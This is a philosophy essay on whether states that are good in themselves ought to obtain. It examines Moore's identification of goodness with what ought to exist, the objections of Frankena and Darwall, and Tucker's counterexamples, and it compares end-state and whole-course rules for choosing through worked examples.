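# Can objectives defined over end-state value endorse states that ought not to obtain?

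## Being good, being useful and being what ought to obtain

Moral philosophers judge how things are, or might be, with two groups of words, one including "good", "bad" and "better" and the other "ought", "right" and "duty". The judgements usually match. Friendship and knowledge are good, for example, and most people would say there ought to be more of both. But something can be good in itself and still do great harm, require too much sacrifice, or come about through a wrong, and then many people hesitate to say that it ought to exist. This matters to anyone writing a rule for choosing, because a person who faithfully follows a rule that rewards whatever is good in itself may end up favouring things that ought not to exist.

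Anna goes to a party on Saturday and enjoys every hour of it until four in the morning. She is ill on Sunday, sleeps badly, misses a deadline on Tuesday, quarrels with a colleague about it and does not have a decent day until the following weekend. Her evening was good while it lasted, but it ruined her week, and she could have stayed at home.

Ancient philosophers discussed this kind of case. In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates asks why people call it wicked to give in to food, drink and sex. He supposes they would answer that the evil lies in the disease and poverty that come later, not in "the actual pleasure of the moment". He contrasts this with physical training, military service and medical treatment, which hurt at the time but which people call good for the health or safety they bring. Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, held that all pleasure is good but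 that "not all pleasure is worthy of choice", since a greater annoyance may follow. Both passages concern what a sensible person will choose. The further question of whether Anna's evening, good as it was, ought to have happened needs its own terms.

### States of affairs and their value

A state of affairs is a way things could be, such as Anna's enjoying herself on Saturday evening. It obtains if things are that way. Philosophers disagree about whether states of affairs are what has value, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) also lists properties, facts and particular instances of properties as candidates. In *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, Tucker (2017) favours states of affairs because whatever has value as an end must be something a person could have as an end, and what people have as ends is that something should be the case.

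A second reason is that people choose between things that have not happened. Someone deciding between a party and a night at home has to compare the two, though one of them will never happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm ascribed value even to states that do not obtain, while W. D. Ross ascribed it only to facts. A follower of Ross can still choose sensibly by comparing the value each state would have if it obtained, but talking about states makes the comparison easier to express.

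States can also be narrow or wide. Anna enjoying herself on Saturday is a narrow state. Anna enjoying herself on Saturday and then being wretched until the next weekend is a wide state that contains the narrow one. A friend who says "that evening was a mistake" probably has the wide state in mind, and can agree that the narrow one was good.

Intrinsic value is the value a thing has in itself or as an end, whatever it leads to. Explanations of why something is good eventually stop at something whose goodness does not come from the goodness of anything further. For example, one might say that helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, that satisfying their needs is good because it pleases them, and that it just is good for people to be pleased. Being intrinsically good differs from being good *for* someone. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one may consistently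 think it bad that villains thrive.

Philosophers also dispute what "in itself" excludes. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, describes a strict view, on which a state's intrinsic goodness depends only on its own internal features, and a looser view, on which it is the portion of the world's goodness located in that state, whatever that portion depends on. If pleasure is good only when a virtuous person feels it, its goodness depends on a relation between the pleasure and something else, so it is intrinsic only on the looser view. Hurka thinks the choice between the views makes no substantive difference, since any claim made with one definition can be restated with the other. Tucker defends the strict view, on which Anna's evening has the same intrinsic value whether or not a ruined week follows it.

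Value as a means is the value a thing has because of the good or bad it causes. G. E. Moore (1903) contrasted it with value in itself in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He wrote that to judge a thing good as a means is to judge both that it will have a particular kind of effect and that this effect will be good in itself. Such judgements may not hold from one situation to another, because a thing's effects depend on the circumstances. If evenings like Anna's are good in themselves, they are good wherever they occur, but they are bad as means only in certain circumstances. At the start of a fortnight's holiday, the same party might have done her little harm. Moore remarked that even the most common rules of conduct involve "the balancing of future bad health against immediate gains".

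Overall value is the value of a state together with everything it brings with it. For Anna's evening, that includes the pleasure, the illness, the missed deadline, the quarrel, and what the evening shut out, such as a pleasant Sunday. Socrates also counted such losses, saying that people call an enjoyment bad when it deprives them of greater pleasures or leads to greater pains. The overall value need not be the sum of the values of the parts. Moore called a whole whose value differs from that sum an "organic whole", and anyone who believes in such wholes will want to judge Anna's eight days together as well as hour by hour. A state can also be good overall without being the best available. A party with no hangover might be good overall but worse than the concert she missed by going.

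### Two uses of "ought"

Claims of ought-to-be, such as "There ought to be less poverty", are about which states of affairs ought to obtain, and they name no agent. Claims of ought-to-do, such as "You ought to pay" said to a diner, are about which acts a particular agent ought to perform. Feldman (1986), in *What Ought to be*, gives everyday examples of the ought-to-be, including the complaint that there ought to be a law against loud motorcycles. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, contrasts "There ought not be childhood death and disease" with "You ought to keep that promise".

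What ought to be the case (the ought-to-be) does not determine what anyone ought to do (the ought-to-do). Finlay and Snedegar (2014), in *One Ought Too Many*, discuss the claim that Larry ought to win the lottery. Even if it is best that Larry wins, it does not follow that anyone has most reason to rig the draw, or that Larry has most reason to buy a ticket, given his low chances. Finlay and Snedegar take from Mark Schroeder a list of features that the ought-to-do has and the ought-to-be lacks. The ought-to-do bears directly on advice, settles the question of what to do, goes with holding people accountable, implies that the agent can do the thing, and is closely related to obligation.

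The requirement that the agent *can* do the thing is perhaps the easiest to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* gives the example "it ought to be the case that there is no past injustice", which makes sense although nobody can change the past. Tucker's example is world peace, which ought to be although none of us can achieve it. Tucker adds that a person may also be obliged to bring about a state that ought not to be, when every option is bad and that state is the least bad.

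Grammar doesn't reliably show whether "ought" evaluates an outcome or says what someone should do. "Larry ought to win the lottery" has the same form as "Vince ought to stop driving drunk", yet on its natural reading it evaluates an outcome without implying that Larry should do anything. In a subtler example that Skibra discusses, Tom promised Bill a dance but has neglected him all night. Many people will accept that Tom ought to dance with Bill but hesitate to say that Bill ought to dance with Tom, although both sentences describe the same dance. If "ought" only evaluated states of affairs, there would be no reason to treat the two sentences differently. Philosophers of language disagree about whether the word therefore has two meanings, and about what exactly an "ought" with no agent amounts to.

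In Anna's case, the distinction raises two questions that are easy to confuse, whether she ought to have gone to the party and whether the state of her enjoying herself that evening ought to have obtained. Suppose instead that she never chose anything. A street festival broke out under her window, she had a wonderful time and no sleep, and the same dreadful week followed. Hurka points out that things nobody chose and nobody could have prevented cannot be right or wrong, but they can be good or evil. In this version Anna did nothing she ought not to have done, but we can still ask whether the state of her having such an evening ought to have obtained.

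### What an objective may score

An objective is a rule for choosing. It assigns a score to each option, and whoever follows it takes the option with the highest score. Here, an objective endorses a state of affairs if following it means choosing an option on which that state obtains. Which states it endorses depends on what the score measures. The score may measure only the intrinsic value of one valued state, such as Anna's pleasure on Saturday. In an end-state objective, it measures the intrinsic value of the state finally reached. In a whole-course objective, it measures everything that happens, including the means and the side effects.

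An example with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. It uses positive numbers for good and negative numbers for bad, and assumes for simplicity that the values can be added together.

| | Saturday evening | The week after | The Sunday at its end | Whole course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 10 | −25 | 2 | −13 |
| Night at home | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

If Anna scores only the pleasure of Saturday evening, she goes to the party, by 10 to 3. If she scores the whole course, she stays at home, by 10 to −13. If she scores only the final state, she has no preference, because by the second Sunday she has recovered and is in the same state either way. But if a fond memory of the party raises the value of that Sunday from 2 to 3, an end-state objective favours the party, even though the week is just as wretched as before.

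An end-state objective can therefore concern a state far in the future and still leave out everything that happens before it, so it is not the same as short-sightedness. The choice it favors also depends on which state counts as final. If Anna had taken Wednesday as her final state, she would have stayed at home. The contrast with a whole-course objective holds only if the final state is described without its past. Someone who describes the second Sunday as "a Sunday reached by way of a ruined week" is including the course of events in the final state.

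The closest precursor of the whole-course objective is Moore's account of right action. For Moore, calling an act the best thing to do means that the act and its consequences together have more intrinsic value than any alternative. An act can therefore be obligatory without having any intrinsic value itself. For example, Anna's putting on her coat and going home at nine need not be good in itself.

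Whether an objective can endorse a state that ought not to obtain depends as much on what "ought to obtain" means as on which of these things the objective scores. If it means only "is good in itself", Anna's evening ought to obtain whatever follows, and nobody can fault an objective for endorsing it. If it means "belongs to the best course of events available", the evening ought not to obtain, but an objective that scores only Saturday's pleasure still endorses it. The end-state objective does too, once the fond memory is enough to make that end state score highest. If it also means that nobody was wronged along the way, even a whole-course objective may endorse a state that ought not to obtain, because the course of events with the highest total value can include a theft.

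Philosophers disagree about how being good relates to being what ought to obtain. Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, reads Moore as identifying the two, so that what is good in itself is what ought to exist for its own sake. Others, including Tucker, hold that some states that are good in themselves ought not to obtain. An intermediate view is that goodness and the ought are linked more weakly, perhaps by a prima facie ought, which holds unless something weightier stands against it. Another view applies the ought to the whole course of events, so that a single state ought to obtain only if it is part of the best course available. Some philosophers also hold that rights and history limit what value can justify. This may be because it matters how a state came about, or because there are side constraints, which are limits on permitted acts that nobody may trade off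 against the value of the result. An example is a duty not to kill one innocent person even to save five.

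## Moore: what is good in itself ought to exist for its own sake

Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, blamed most disagreement in ethics on philosophers who try to answer a question before finding out exactly what it is. He thought they had almost always confused the question "What kind of things ought to exist for their own sakes?" with the question "What kind of actions ought we to perform?" He treated the first as the same question as what is good in itself, or has intrinsic value. The second concerns right action and duty.

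Moore thought that no answer to the first question can be proved. A person can only get the question clear and then see whether the answer is true. He called such answers "intuitions", meaning only that they cannot be proved, and he thought people could be wrong about them. An answer to the second question can be proved, at least in principle, but the proof needs truths about what the act will cause as well as truths about what is good in itself. So somebody who says that Anna's evening was good in itself has answered only the first question. Both questions contain the word "ought", however, and it is not obvious what the first "ought" adds to "good".

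### Why Moore thought "good" indefinable

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore argued that good cannot be defined, in the sense of being analysed into parts. He accepted that one can explain how English speakers use "good", or translate it as *gut* or *bon*. One can define a horse by listing its legs, head, heart and liver and saying how they are arranged. One can even describe a chimaera to someone who has never seen one, because that person already knows lions, goats and snakes. But things without parts cannot be analysed, and Moore thought that yellow and good were both of this kind. A physicist can say which vibrations of light accompany yellow, but the vibrations are not what we see when we see yellow. Similarly, all good things may share some further property, such as being pleasant, but that property would still not be goodness. Moore called confusing the two the "naturalistic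 fallacy".

Moore thought that the adjective "good" cannot be analysed, but that we may still be able to find out which things are good. He called all of these things together "the good" and hoped to discover what it consists of, which he thought might turn out to be pleasure and intelligence.

Moore's main argument, in section 13, works by elimination. "Good" stands for something simple, something complex that one could analyse, or nothing at all. To rule out a complex meaning, Moore tests a definition he considers fairly plausible, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire.

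1. Suppose that "A is good" means "A is one of the things we desire to desire".
2. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire A, and we understand this as easily as we understood the question whether A is good.
3. If the definition were right, the new question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?"
4. Nobody who asks whether it is good to desire to desire A has anything so complicated in mind.
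5. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire". Moore thought that every other proposed definition would fail in the same way.

Moore rejects the remaining possibility, that "good" means nothing, by arguing that someone who asks whether pleasure is, after all, good is not wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. The question makes sense, and it differs from the question whether pleasure is desired or approved of. Later philosophers named this the open question argument, because knowing all of a thing's natural properties seems to leave open whether it is good. Darwall thinks "different question" describes what Moore wrote more closely.

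Philosophers still disagree about how much Moore's open-question argument proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), a very influential objection since the 1970s has been that two concepts can pick out a single property. "Water" and "H2O" are different concepts, but experiments showed that they refer to the same substance. Goodness might be identical with pleasantness in the same way. Defenders of Moore reply that being water means being whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves chemistry to discover what that is, while the concept of goodness leaves nothing similar to discover. Another objection is that correct analyses can be surprising, so an open question is weak evidence against a definition. Defenders reply that a correct analysis usually comes to look like a truth about meaning once people have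 accepted it, but "pleasure is good" never does, even to people who are convinced that nothing else is good.

Whoever is right about this, the argument does not show that "good" is more basic than "ought". The definitions Moore attacks all use terms that are not evaluative, such as pleasure, desire or evolution. If "good" is instead defined as what one ought to desire, the question "One ought to desire this for itself, but is it good?" is much less clearly open. Even if it is open, the definition does not turn ethics into a branch of psychology or biology, which was the outcome Moore most wanted to prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore allowed in an unfinished preface to a second edition that such a definition would leave the essentials of his position intact. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Moore credited as the only earlier writer to see that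 "good" is indefinable, took "ought" as the basic notion and used it to define "good".

### One property with several names

Section 13 of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* ends by claiming that whenever people think of "intrinsic value" or "intrinsic worth", or say that a thing "ought to exist", they have in mind the one property that Moore means by "good". He treats these expressions as names for the same property, so he is not inferring an ought from a fact about goodness. If he is right, there is no state that is good in itself but ought not to exist for its own sake. Anyone who offers an example of one either is using "ought to exist" in another sense or has shown that Moore was mistaken about what people have in mind.

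Moore includes the words "for its own sake" in the preface but not in that sentence of section 13, and they make a great difference. If we say that Anna's evening ought to have existed for its own sake, we are saying something in favour of the evening considered alone. If we say only that it ought to have existed, we seem to be judging the evening together with the week that followed. The identity is plausible for the first claim but much less plausible for the second.

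Moore's own open-question test gives a reason to think that "good in itself" and "ought to exist" are two notions. "Her evening was good in itself, but ought it to have existed?" seems a real question, and a different one from "Was what was good in itself good in itself?" A defender can answer that the question seems open only because we hear it as a question about the whole week, and that it is no longer open once we add "for its own sake". This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the identity, because a thing that ought to exist for its own sake may now be a thing that, everything considered, ought not to exist.

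To find out which things are good in themselves, Moore recommends imagining that they "existed absolutely by themselves". To compare two things, he asks whether it would be better for the first or the second to exist alone. In the best-known use of this isolation test, he imagines two worlds without minds, a beautiful one with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and an ugly one. He judges that it is better for the beautiful one to exist, although he concedes later in the same book that beauty nobody sees may have little value or none. The greatest goods he finds this way are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty.

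Anna's evening would probably pass the test. If we imagine a universe that contains only her enjoyment, as far as anyone can imagine enjoyment on its own, it seems better for that universe to exist than for nothing to exist. But that universe has no Sunday in it, so the test removes everything that made us doubt whether the evening ought to have happened. The test is meant to do this, since effects are irrelevant to intrinsic value, but as a result, passing it doesn't show whether a thing ought to exist in a world where it has effects.

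Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, stated the principle behind the test, which is the strict view that Tucker also defends. Whether a thing has intrinsic value, and how much, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question", so anything exactly like it must have the same amount. Moore held that this would be true even in a universe with different causal laws, just as anything exactly like a given yellow patch would still be yellow there. He contrasted this view with a theory on which "better" means "favoured by evolution". Which of two types evolution favours is an objective matter, but different natural laws could reverse the answer, so being better in this sense would not be intrinsic.

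Moore also held that goodness depends only on a thing's intrinsic nature but, unlike yellowness, is not itself an intrinsic property. A list of all of a thing's intrinsic properties would describe it completely without mentioning its value. Moore was sure that goodness differs in kind from intrinsic properties, but he admitted that he could not say what the difference is.

Moore's identity of 1903 and his principle of 1922 together imply that how a thing came about, what was given up for it and what it leads to have no bearing on whether it ought to exist for its own sake. Moore did not extend the principle to right, wrong and duty. He thought that these are not intrinsic, though they have a fixed relation to a value that is.

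### What we ought to aim at

In sections 15 to 17 of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore explains why nobody can move directly from what is good in itself to what people should pursue. His explanation builds on his distinction between value in itself and value as a means. He holds that to judge an act good as a means, in the sense that matters for conduct, is to judge that it does "the greatest good of which the circumstances admit", not merely some good.

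Moore then argues that answering the question "What ought we to aim at securing?" requires knowledge of causes, even though a list of good things might seem enough. He writes that judgements about which ends our acts ought to produce are not "pure judgments of intrinsic value", and neither are judgements about which acts we ought to perform.

One reason is that an answer has to name something people can bring about. It would have been good if a composer who died at thirty had finished her last opera, but nobody can bring that about now. The laws of nature limit the intrinsic value of the best results we can achieve.

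Moore's other reason is that the best results we can produce may have no intrinsic value, because their whole importance may lie in something good they make possible later. Suppose a town can pay for either a summer festival or repairs to its dam. Only the festival would be good in itself, but if the dam will otherwise burst and flood the town, the town ought to repair the dam.

A person who argues from "this is good in itself" to "this ought to be pursued" must also establish that someone can bring the thing about, that any bad effects of the thing or of producing it do not outweigh its goodness, and that no available alternative would have better results. These premises depend on causal claims, which reflection on the thing itself cannot supply. The claim that what is good in itself ought to exist for its own sake does not supply them either. So although Moore treated goodness and this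 ought as one property, his view does not support a rule that people ought to bring about whatever is good in itself.

In section 100, Moore also provides an objection to end-state objectives. He points out that a thing that is good in itself has exactly the same value if it exists now as a thing of the same kind that someone will bring about in the future. People who regard everything they do as a means tend to forget this. If they always gave up a present good for the sake of a later one, they would spend their whole lives ensuring that life continued, and what makes life worth having would never exist. Someone who follows an end-state objective makes this mistake systematically, because they give no weight to anything good that exists before the end.

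### Duty as whatever produces most good

Moore turns to the second question of his preface in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica*. In section 89 he says that "right" can mean nothing but "cause of a good result". He thinks it "demonstrably certain" that to call an act my duty is to say that it will produce the greatest possible amount of good in the universe.

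1. To call an act someone's absolute duty is to say that performing it is "unique in respect of value".
2. The act cannot be unique by being the only valuable thing in the world, since every dutiful act would then be the only valuable thing.
3. It cannot be unique by having more intrinsic value than anything else in the world, since every dutiful act would then be the best thing.
4. So it can be unique only in the sense that the whole world will be better if the person performs it than if the person does anything else.

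Moore supports the last step by pointing out that acts have effects, and that the value of the effects matters to the total just as much as the value of the act. He therefore agrees that an *act* can be very good in itself and still be one that ought not to be done, if a less valuable act would have left more good in the universe. He thinks that doing justice though the heavens fall is right only if the universe gains more from the justice than it loses when the heavens fall.

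The weak point is the first premise, that a duty must be unique in value. Suppose Anna promised to return fifty pounds to Ben today, but could give the money to Carla instead. Suppose the results would be equally good either way, counting Ben's disappointment, the damage to trust and everything else. Most people would say that she has a duty to repay Ben. On Moore's definition, both acts are permissible and neither is a duty, because they produce equal good. Her promise singles out repaying Ben. A follower of Moore can accept that Anna has no duty to repay him, but needs a reason other than the argument of section 89, which assumes that only value can single out a duty.

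Darwall finds an equivocation in the argument. If an act is my duty, then in one sense it is certainly the best thing for me to do. By the fourth step, however, Moore is evaluating how good it is for the world to contain the state of my performing the act. A person can accept that duty is the best thing to do and deny that it always produces the best state. Moore also treats "it would have been better if she had not done it" as obviously equivalent to "she ought not to have done it". Opponents who think that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results deny this equivalence. The argument will therefore convince only people who already agree with its conclusion.

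Bertrand Russell made a quicker objection in 1904, and Moore soon accepted it. If "you ought to do this" means "this will produce the most good", then "you ought to do what will produce the most good" means only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. But people who argue about that principle are not arguing about a tautology. Russell was applying Moore's own open question argument to Moore's definition of "ought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore treated "ought" and "good" as separate notions by the time he published *Ethics* in 1912. He still believed that people always ought to produce the most good, but he now considered this a self-evident principle instead of a definition, and he allowed that one can deny it without contradiction.

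The principle is hard to apply. Moore writes that to show an act is a duty, one would need to know its effects "throughout an infinite future", the value of each, and the same for every alternative. He concludes that nobody ever has reason to suppose that a particular act is a duty in this strict sense. At most, people can compare a few likely options over the near future, and even this assumes that remote effects will not reverse the result. Moore offers some support for this assumption by observing that an act's effects seem to diminish over time until they make almost no difference to anything important, but he admits that nobody has proved the assumption.

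### What is true in "the end never justifies the means"

If duty is whatever produces the most good, then the end always justifies the means, as Moore says in section 89. He adds that people who deny this may still be expressing some truth, which he explains in section 99. Some rules, such as those against murder and theft, are useful when most people keep them, and most people do. Breaking such a rule would occasionally have the best results. But anyone who believes they have found one of these occasions is probably wrong, because the occasions are rare, because we know little about the effects of our acts and their value, and because we usually want something that we would get by breaking the rule. Moore concludes that although we can be sure there are exceptions, "we can never know which those cases are", so we ought never to break the rule.

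Suppose, for example, that keeping a rule is better in 990 cases out of 1,000, and that a careful person can tell whether a case is an exception nine times out of ten. This person will recognise nine of the ten real exceptions, but will also mistake 99 of the ordinary cases for exceptions. Only nine of the 108 cases that look like exceptions, or one in twelve, will be real ones. This person therefore does better by always keeping the rule, unless breaking it rightly gains far more than breaking it wrongly loses.

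Moore adds that even a justified exception sets a bad example. Other people will notice that it resembles ordinary wrongdoing and miss the special circumstances, and the person who made the exception will find it easier to make another. Moore even thinks it right to punish someone for an act that was right in their case, if acts of that kind are generally wrong.

This is much weaker than what most people mean by the maxim. Moore's advice covers only rules that are both useful and widely kept, and in other cases he tells people to weigh the results directly. His advice also rests entirely on human ignorance. If someone knew that a murder would produce the most good, counting the example it set, Moore would have to say they ought to commit it, whereas a side constraint would still forbid it. His argument gives fallible people a reason not to apply a whole-course objective case by case, but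 no reason to think that the objective scores anything wrongly.

### Frankena's objection and the later dispute

In a 1942 essay on Moore's philosophy, William Frankena asked how claims about "good" can imply claims about "ought" if they do not include an ought in their content, as Hurka (2003) summarizes the difficulty in *Moore in the Middle*. Moore had compared goodness to yellowness. A person can learn that something is yellow without learning what to do or want. If goodness is a simple quality too, it seems a person could learn that a state is good and still wonder why anyone should care. But if calling a state good does include an ought, then its content can be spelled out, for example as the claim that people ought to desire the state or bring it about, so goodness is not simple.

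The objection also affects the open question argument. In a passage Darwall quotes, Frankena wrote that ethical judgements seem irreducible to natural ones because of "their apparently normative character", that is, because they seem to tell some agent what he ought to do. If this is why "it is pleasant, but is it good?" stays open, then Moore's best argument for the simplicity of goodness depends on goodness involving an ought, which a simple quality could not contain.

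Moore replied to his critics in the same volume. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still preferred the view that "good" is simple and treated "ought" as a distinct notion. On this view, facts about goodness explain why we ought to respond to good things in certain ways. That we ought to do so follows "from the very nature" of goodness but is not part of what "good" means. Similarly, if a thing is red all over, it follows that it is not green all over, although "not green" is not part of the meaning of "red".

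This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes section 13 hard to interpret. If "ought to exist" is just another name for the simple quality, then it is not a real ought, and the claim that good things ought to exist means only that they are good. If it is a real ought, then it follows from goodness, and Moore was wrong to treat the two as one property.

Hurka grants that Frankena's difficulty is real but still defends Moore's view as a serious competitor. He argues that a satisfactory account of "good" must allow for good states that no one has the power to choose, and must let a state's goodness be the reason why people should produce it when they can. Defining the good as what we ought to produce meets neither requirement. Defining it as what we ought to desire does better, but Hurka doubts that it is free of problems, since we cannot always control our desires. He concludes that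 every view faces some difficulty.

Darwall sides with Frankena and Sidgwick. He argues that an ought gets its sense from a norm, and that a norm must be able to guide someone who could also violate it. States of affairs cannot follow norms. When a driver turns the key and says that the car ought to start, the car has no obligation, and any ought concerns what the driver should expect. Darwall concludes that "this state ought to exist" is incomplete until we add who ought to do what about it, such as desire it or care about it. Even then, a further argument is needed to show that anyone ought to act, because a person can know that some act would make the whole world better and still sensibly ask whether there is a reason to do something else.

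This argument depends heavily on the premise that every real ought governs something that norms can guide. Someone who thinks "there ought to be no childhood disease" is true and complete will reject this premise. The disagreement is older than Frankena's essay. Hurka notes that Moore's contemporary Hastings Rashdall took "ought to be" as the basic notion of ethics, and that C. D. Broad and W. D. Ross later objected that states of affairs cannot have obligations.

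In *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics* (2025), Darwall maintains his position in the dispute and adds that Moore explains "desirable" as "what it is good to desire". If we then explain "good" as "what ought to exist", and that in turn as "desirable", a state is desirable just when the desire for it is desirable. This is odd, because whether something is desirable should depend on what it is like, not on the merits of the desire.

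But Darwall now thinks that his own earlier work, like Frankena's, tied goodness too closely to action. An ethical judgement can imply that people ought to have some attitude without implying that they ought to do anything. If so, the fact that Anna's evening was good in itself may imply that she ought to want such evenings for what they are like, without settling whether she ought to have gone to the party.

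## The counterexamples: states good as ends and bad as means

Moore holds that whatever is good in itself ought to exist, so a single state that is good in itself but ought not to exist would prove him wrong. Tucker states the principle as a conditional: if something is intrinsically good, then it ought to exist, or obtain. This is weaker than Moore's claim that "good" and "ought to exist" name one property, because it allows that some things ought to exist without being good in themselves, such as a vaccine, which ought to exist only for the sake of the health it protects. A counterexample to the conditional would also refute Moore's stronger claim.

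Moore described intrinsic value as depending only on a thing's intrinsic features, as something the thing could not lack, and as something it would keep if it existed alone. But the validity of an argument, an example Tucker borrows from Fred Feldman, also fits this description, and validity is not an ethical kind of goodness. The principle that good things ought to exist would let Tucker distinguish them from valid arguments and explain why intrinsic value matters to ethics.

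Tucker nevertheless thinks the principle is false, because some states are "good as ends, but bad as means". He cites Feldman's *Doing the Best We Can* (1986) and 1998 article *Hyperventilating about intrinsic value* for this objection. More broadly, the article distinguishes eight marks by which philosophers from Plato to Chisholm have tried to pick out intrinsic goodness, and examines four of them, including dependence on a thing's intrinsic nature. Feldman argues that each of the four is problematic and that they point to different conceptions of intrinsic goodness. If he is right, a Moorean who gives up the link with what ought to exist cannot simply fall back on one of these four.

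### Lucy and her neighbours

In Tucker's own example, Lucy can be happy only if others are miserable. Tucker says her happiness may be intrinsically good but ought not to obtain.

If Lucy is happy because she enjoys watching people suffer, a critic can deny that her happiness is good at all. Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, points out that one may think it good that Bill is pleased about something and still deny that his pleasure in Hillary's suffering is good. Suppose instead that Lucy is happy about her garden. Whenever she is happy, she sings so loudly and so late that forty people in her building get no sleep, and she doesn't know that anyone can hear her. If anyone's happiness is good in itself, hers is, even though it makes forty people miserable.

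In another version, a faulty boiler sends all the building's heat to Lucy's flat, so she is warm and happy while her neighbours are freezing and miserable. Her happiness does not cause their misery, so it is not strictly bad as a means. But she still cannot be happy unless they are miserable, and the case against her happiness seems about as strong as before. The objection therefore applies to any good state that cannot obtain without enough that is bad, whether or not the good state causes the bad. The amount of bad matters because most people would say that Lucy's happiness ought to obtain if her singing woke one neighbour for one minute.

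A defender of the principle might reply that Lucy ought to be happy and her neighbours ought to sleep, and that it is a pity they cannot all have what they ought to have. Tucker cannot easily dismiss this reply, having allowed that world peace ought to be even though none of us can achieve it. If what ought to be can be unattainable, then perhaps it ought to be that Lucy is happy and the building is quiet, even though her singing makes this impossible.

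But this reply answers a different question. Everyone can agree that ideally Lucy would be happy without harming anyone. The question in Tucker's example is whether she ought to be happy given that the others will be miserable if she is, and it is hard to answer yes. The example therefore refutes the principle only if we take facts of this kind as given when judging what ought to obtain.

### A good state with a better alternative

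Tucker's second example does not depend on this. In it, Lucy is already overjoyed. The state of her being only moderately pleased is good, but Tucker says it would be a mistake to claim that it now ought to obtain.

Nothing in this example is bad. Lucy's moderate pleasure would harm nobody, and we can suppose it would have the same effects as her joy. Her moderate pleasure ought not to obtain because she would have to lose something better. The word "only" makes the two states exclude each other, since an overjoyed person is also at least moderately pleased.

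Whether the moderate pleasure ought to obtain depends on whether something better is possible, but Tucker compares it with what obtains at present. Suppose Lucy is bored, and either of two letters may arrive this morning. One from her sister would leave her overjoyed, and one from her bank would leave her moderately pleased. Moderate pleasure would be an improvement on boredom, but her joy is what ought to obtain. If her sister had not written, the moderate pleasure would be what ought to obtain, even though it is equally good in both cases.

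The reply about ideals does not help here, because in the ideal course of events Lucy is overjoyed. The principle also has a strange consequence when good states exclude each other:

1. Lucy's being overjoyed at noon is good in itself, and so is her being only moderately pleased at noon.
2. By the principle, each of these states ought to obtain.
3. If each of two states ought to obtain, then it ought to be the case that both obtain.
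4. Lucy cannot be both overjoyed and only moderately pleased at noon.
5. So something impossible ought to obtain.

Step 3 is a common assumption in the logic of "ought". Some philosophers reject it because they believe in real dilemmas, in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. But Lucy is not in a dilemma, since she is overjoyed and nothing has gone wrong.

An objective that scores only Lucy's happiness endorses her happiness in the noisy building, because her neighbours' misery does not affect the score. It does not endorse her moderate pleasure when she could be overjoyed, because whoever follows it takes the highest-scoring option. It endorses the worse alternative only when the better one is good in a way it does not score, for example if Lucy could spend the afternoon comforting a friend. A rule that accepted any option containing something good would give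 the wrong answer in both of Tucker's examples.

### Constant value and a varying "ought"

Both examples support a general argument:

1. An intrinsically good state has the same intrinsic value in all circumstances.
2. Some intrinsically good states ought to obtain in some circumstances and ought not to obtain in others.
3. So, in some circumstances, an intrinsically good state ought not to obtain.

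The first premise rules out the reply that Lucy's happiness stops being good when her neighbours wake up. The second premise has to be about *good* states, because the conclusion would not follow if only neutral states, such as a chair's being by the window, varied in this way.

The argument applies to much more than happiness. For almost any good state, such as a friendship or an understanding of a theorem, we can describe circumstances in which it leads to disaster. The exception is a state that includes everything that ever happens, since it can have no effects outside itself. But even a good history of the whole world may not be the one that ought to obtain, if a better history was possible.

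Moore accepted the first premise. He thought it "impossible for what is strictly one and the same thing" to have intrinsic value in one set of circumstances and lack it in another. He inferred this from his view that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic nature. If the value differs, the nature must differ, and then we no longer have the same thing. Tucker objects that this argument would also show that nothing could have had different intrinsic properties. A person's mass is intrinsic, for example, but the person could have had less mass.

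Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, conclude that a concrete object could have had a different intrinsic value. A ship, for example, could have been another colour, so if its intrinsic value depends partly on its colour, that value could have been different too. Tucker avoids this difficulty by holding that only states of affairs have intrinsic value. Lucy's being happy consists of Lucy and the property of being happy, and a state with any other constituents would be a different state. If the value of a state depends only on its constituents, that value cannot vary.

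Bradley warns that a thing can have its intrinsic value necessarily without necessarily being good on the whole, because an intrinsically good thing may have very bad consequences. Similarly, Mooreans hold only that adding something intrinsically good makes the world better *other things equal*, so they already accept that a good thing can make the world worse by bringing about something very bad.

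### Value that depends on relations

Christine Korsgaard and Shelly Kagan have challenged the idea that value as an end must be constant, arguing that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its relations to other things. Kagan's best-known example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Bradley reports that Kagan thinks destroying it might reasonably seem to "diminish the value of the world as such", even if we ignore its usefulness to historians and museums. An identical pen from the same workshop would not have this value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that is valuable because humans have never touched it.

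Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen share this conclusion but find a confusion in Korsgaard's argument for it. Korsgaard holds that our ends get their value from our interests and choices, and infers that this value is extrinsic. But what confers value on a thing may differ from the features that make it valuable. In chess, the position on the board makes a move legal, even though the rules are human conventions. Likewise, if people confer value on a melody because of how it sounds, its value still depends on its internal features. This objection doesn't apply to Kagan's argument, because the pen's history is itself what makes the pen valuable.

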